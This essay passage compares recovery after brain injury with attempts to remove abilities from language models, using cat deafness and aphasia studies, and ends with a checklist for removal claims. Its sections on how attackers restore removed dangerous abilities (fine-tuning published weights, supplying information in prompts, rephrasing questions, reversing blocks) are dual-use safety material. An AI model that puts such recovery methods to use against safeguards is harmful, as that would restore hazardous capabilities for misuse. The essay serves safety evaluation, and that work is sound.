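A patient's brain keeps changing after an injury. The patient still has to dress, eat and ask for things, and each attempt gives some practice at the lost function. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so conversation doesn't strengthen its connections, and it relearns a removed ability only if someone trains it.

Who can retrain a model to restore a removed ability depends on access. If a company runs the model on its own servers and does not offer fine-tuning, outside users can't retrain it, though they can still supply information in a prompt or look for wording that gets around a block. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable data and computing power can try. The developer could also restore the ability by accident during a routine update, since training on harmless text has brought back unlearned material in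 several experiments.

Unlike gradual recovery after brain damage, self-repair in a language model doesn't build up over time, because each computation starts from the same weights. A developer can measure it as soon as the ablation is in place, whereas a neurologist may have to follow a patient for a year to measure recovery.

Researchers can also copy a model, try a different attack on each copy, and train another model from scratch without the target data. Copying helps attackers too. A patient can't pass recovered speech on to other patients, but a person who restores a model's dangerous ability can distribute the restored model to thousands of others.

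Permanent loss has different causes in brains and models. An adult who has had a large stroke still hears plenty of language but may lack the tissue to relearn it. A damaged model usually has enough capacity left, because training can reuse its disabled units or recruit others, and an engineer can add more. But an attacker trying to restore a removed capability may lack the data. Chang and Lambon Ralph's network is a partial exception because it ran short of units.

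### Withheld data and congenital deafness

Filtering the training data is more like raising an animal without a particular kind of experience than damaging its brain, because filtering destroys no part of the model. Studying people born deaf can test that comparison, since a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, can supply the missing experience later.

In one strain of cats, the structure in the inner ear that converts sound into nerve signals degenerates before hearing begins, but the auditory nerve survives. For *Recruitment of the Auditory Cortex in Congenitally Deaf Cats* (1999), Klinke, Kral and colleagues fitted six kittens of this strain with an implant in one ear at three to four months old. The kittens wore a sound processor day and night, and the researchers rewarded them with food for responding to a tone.

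The kittens' ears moved in response to sound as soon as the researchers switched the processor on. Within one to three weeks, the kittens responded reliably to the tone. They also searched for the sources of sounds and learned to respond to human calls.

Even in deaf cats that had never received stimulation, a pulse through an implant activated the auditory cortex within 30 milliseconds. These cats lacked the later activity, from around 150 milliseconds onward, that suggests further processing within the cortex. That activity was present after only one month of hearing. In one cat stimulated for 5.5 months, the responsive area of cortex was 7.3 times as large as in the unstimulated deaf cats. *Hearing after congenital deafness* also reports larger responsive areas on both sides of the brain in kittens stimulated for 2 to 5.5 months.

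The brain uses some of the deprived cortex for vision in the meantime. Deaf cats need one auditory area to locate objects by sight, and *Functional and structural changes throughout the auditory system* describes another that lets them locate lights at the edge of their visual field better than hearing cats do. One might expect such areas to have stopped responding to sound.

In *Cross-Modal Plasticity in Higher-Order Auditory Cortex of Congenitally Deaf Cats*, Land, Baumhoff and colleagues (2016) tested another of these areas, which deaf cats use to detect visual motion. They compared five adult deaf cats with four hearing cats, whose inner-ear cells they had destroyed just before the test so that both groups received auditory input only through implants. In the deaf cats, the area still responded strongly to the implants. Some scattered neurons responded to light, but they were separate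 from those that responded to the implants. Because the cats were anaesthetised, the experiment shows that signals reached the area but not that the cats could have used them to hear.

Some evidence suggests a larger change. In *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, Meredith and Allman (2012) found that touch activated 72 per cent of the units they recorded in three ferrets with early hearing loss, compared with 1 per cent in hearing animals. But a neuron that responds to touch may still be able to respond to sound, which is the ability the implant experiments tested.

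Filtering training data differs from deafness because the pathway from a deaf kitten's ear to its cortex forms without sound. An untrained language model has an architecture but random weights, so it has no ready-made pathway for virology. A filtered model's general knowledge of biology can help it learn virology, but it lacks details found only in the removed documents. Knowledge of virology is more like the kittens' association between the tone and food, which they had to learn from experience.

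Deprivation can also make later learning harder for a brain. Klinke and colleagues observe that people deaf from birth have disappointing results when they receive implants as adults, while early implantation can lead to nearly perfect spoken communication. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes a similar effect in kittens, which saw very poorly with an eye that had been kept closed for their first few months. Later work found that letting such kittens use both eyes can reverse much of the deficit. The filtering experiments did not reveal a comparable barrier, as Shilov and colleagues' filtered models caught up with an ordinary model in biology after enough fine-tuning.

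### Damaged language models and people with aphasia

If language models and brains organised language similarly, damage to each might cause similar errors. Three research projects tested this in 2026 by giving damaged models some of the tasks that clinicians use with patients.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most favourable to the comparison. The researchers used records from 214 stroke patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences or answered short questions. They trained a statistical model to use each patient's mix of errors to estimate the damage in 24 language-related regions of the left hemisphere.

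The researchers then damaged one layer at a time in a language model with 13 billion weights. They changed some of the weights w by random amounts ε:

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

For example, if w is 0.5 and ε is −0.4, the new weight is 0.3. The researchers gave the damaged model the same tasks and entered its errors into the statistical model, which estimated the brain lesion associated with them. They compared this estimate with the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the damaged model's, and with the lesions of randomly chosen groups of five patients.

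The matched patients' lesions fitted the estimate better than the random baseline in 67.1 per cent of 1,987 conditions for picture naming and 68.3 per cent of 2,228 for sentence completion. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. Damaged models also made far fewer errors in the sounds of words than patients did.

This is weak evidence that the language model is organised like a brain. The same pool of patients supplied both the matches and the data from which the statistical model learned which lesions accompany which errors, so any plausible mix of errors might produce a better-than-random match. Entering invented error profiles would show how much of the result came from the language model. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the link they found between error types and brain regions may come from the patients'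 data. Some of them also have a financial interest in the method through companies that hold patents on it.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared symptoms instead of estimated lesions. In each test, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer, using five models with about 1 billion weights each. Another language model then applied the same checklist of aphasia symptoms to the models' outputs and to 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech from people with and without aphasia.

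Every symptom on the checklist appeared in the damaged models, but in different proportions than in the human texts. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human texts and 0.3 per cent of the models' outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9 and 43.4 per cent respectively. Many of the lesions were mild, which could explain a lower rate of symptoms overall, but not why some symptoms were more common than in the human texts and others rarer. The models always chose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition and probably inflated the figure for loops.

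The symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that human experts had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts matched a template for one of the classical types of aphasia, while none of 255 model outputs did. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers together. A test that ablates one layer at a time may therefore miss that layer's contribution in a larger model.

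In a third project, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for lesions that would imitate a chosen type of aphasia. They used a classifier trained to recognise normal speech, several types of aphasia and the scrambled text typical of a broken model. For 11 models, they ranked the attention heads by how much ablating each one increased the classifier's probability for the chosen type. They added heads to the lesion in that order until the probability exceeded 50 per cent, then removed any unnecessary heads.

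Researchers found a suitable lesion in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, but the chosen type of aphasia rarely appeared outside the task used to find the lesion. On other prompts, lesions meant to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 scored answers. They still did more general damage, as the median number of correct answers on 15 short language questions fell from 8.5 to 4. A developer who uses one test to choose which components to ablate could likewise remove an ability on that test while damaging the model in other ways elsewhere.

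The researchers also tried to reverse the lesions by removing the pattern of activity associated with the chosen type of aphasia. This ended the aphasia-like output in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those answers were scrambled text. Removing random patterns ended it almost as often. To show recovery, researchers therefore have to check that normal performance has returned, not just that the output has changed.

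The main experiments in all three projects compare the effects of damage, not recovery over time. Even if the models made exactly the same errors as patients, that would not show that they recover in the same way. To find out, researchers would need to retrain the damaged models and measure how each kind of error changes.

### How much weight removal can bear

The differences in access and method lead to three positions on how far a developer should rely on removal. The most sceptical is that unlearning only hides knowledge and that developers should disregard it when deciding whether to release a model. Supporters can cite Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates and the return of knowledge after training on harmless text. An attacker who has the weights needs only one method that works and can keep trying after the developer has finished testing. A developer who wrongly believes the knowledge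 is gone could also publish weights that it would otherwise have kept private.

This case is strong for published weights but weaker for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers. Suppressed knowledge is harder to obtain than knowledge the model offers freely, even if a determined attacker could recover it. Removal can therefore be useful alongside refusal training, monitoring and limits on access.

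Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They argue that unlearning can't be a comprehensive solution, partly because the same information can be both beneficial and harmful, and a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. They also point out that unlearning can conflict with existing safety mechanisms, so adding it may weaken them. But they still want to find realistic uses for unlearning within a broader safety framework.

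Combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of defeating each of two safeguards. The attacker defeats both 1 per cent of the time if the chances are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if any fine-tuning that defeats one also defeats the other. O'Brien and colleagues' safeguards shared a weakness, since every combination failed against fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing hazardous information.

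The most ambitious position is that removing capabilities during training can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One type of safety case, based on inability, claims that the model could not cause the harm even if a user tried to make it. Filtering suits this argument because the developer can explain the inability by saying that the model never learned the necessary information. The argument does not depend on the model refusing requests or on a block continuing to work.

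The relearning tests on filtered and confined models support a limited version of this claim. But those models were small by current standards, filters miss some documents, and a prompt can supply what training left out. Barez and colleagues' point about combining harmless information also applies, because a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge that way.

Anyone making an inability argument therefore has to specify the model, the harmful task, the tools available and the amount of further training an attacker could do. On present evidence, the argument is more convincing for detailed facts than for general skills, and for models without web access than for models that can search. If the weights are published, they can claim at most that restoring the ability would be about as hard for an attacker as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

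### Checks for a claim of removal

Ebbinghaus's measure of how much time he saved in relearning offers a simple way to express the most important comparison:

saving = 1 − (training the treated model needs ÷ training the reference needs)

The strictly filtered model in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment can serve as a rough reference. It needed 350 steps, while the model treated with RMU needed 50, a saving of 1 − 50/350, or 86 per cent. The SGTM model also needed 350, so its saving was zero. A saving near zero supports a claim of erasure only if the treated model can still learn other new material normally. Otherwise, relearning may be slow because the treatment damaged the model's ability to learn.

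A developer who claims to have removed an ability should be able to show that the claim passes these checks:

- **Scope.** The claim names the ability, who can change the weights, what tools the model can use and how much retraining it should withstand.
- **Varied tests.** The model fails in several question formats and on tasks that the developer did not use to choose the intervention. It still writes coherently and performs well on other subjects.
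- **Backups.** If the developer ablated components, a further search finds no others that support the ability once those are gone. Random ablations of the same size serve as a control.
- **Release without training.** The ability does not return when testers lower the numerical precision of the weights, rephrase the questions or reverse a suspected block.
- **Held-out facts.** Retraining on some of the removed facts does not restore unrelated ones that testers left out.
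- **Harmless retraining.** The ability does not return after training on related background text or on sentences with the same form as the forgotten answers.
- **Direct relearning.** The model needs about as much data and training as a never-trained reference of the same size and general ability, even when testers use the most effective training settings they can find.
- **Supplied information.** Testers measure what the model can do with relevant documents in the prompt and, if users will have web access, with a search tool.
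- **Later changes.** The developer repeats the tests after any further training, and independent testers try methods that the developer did not choose.
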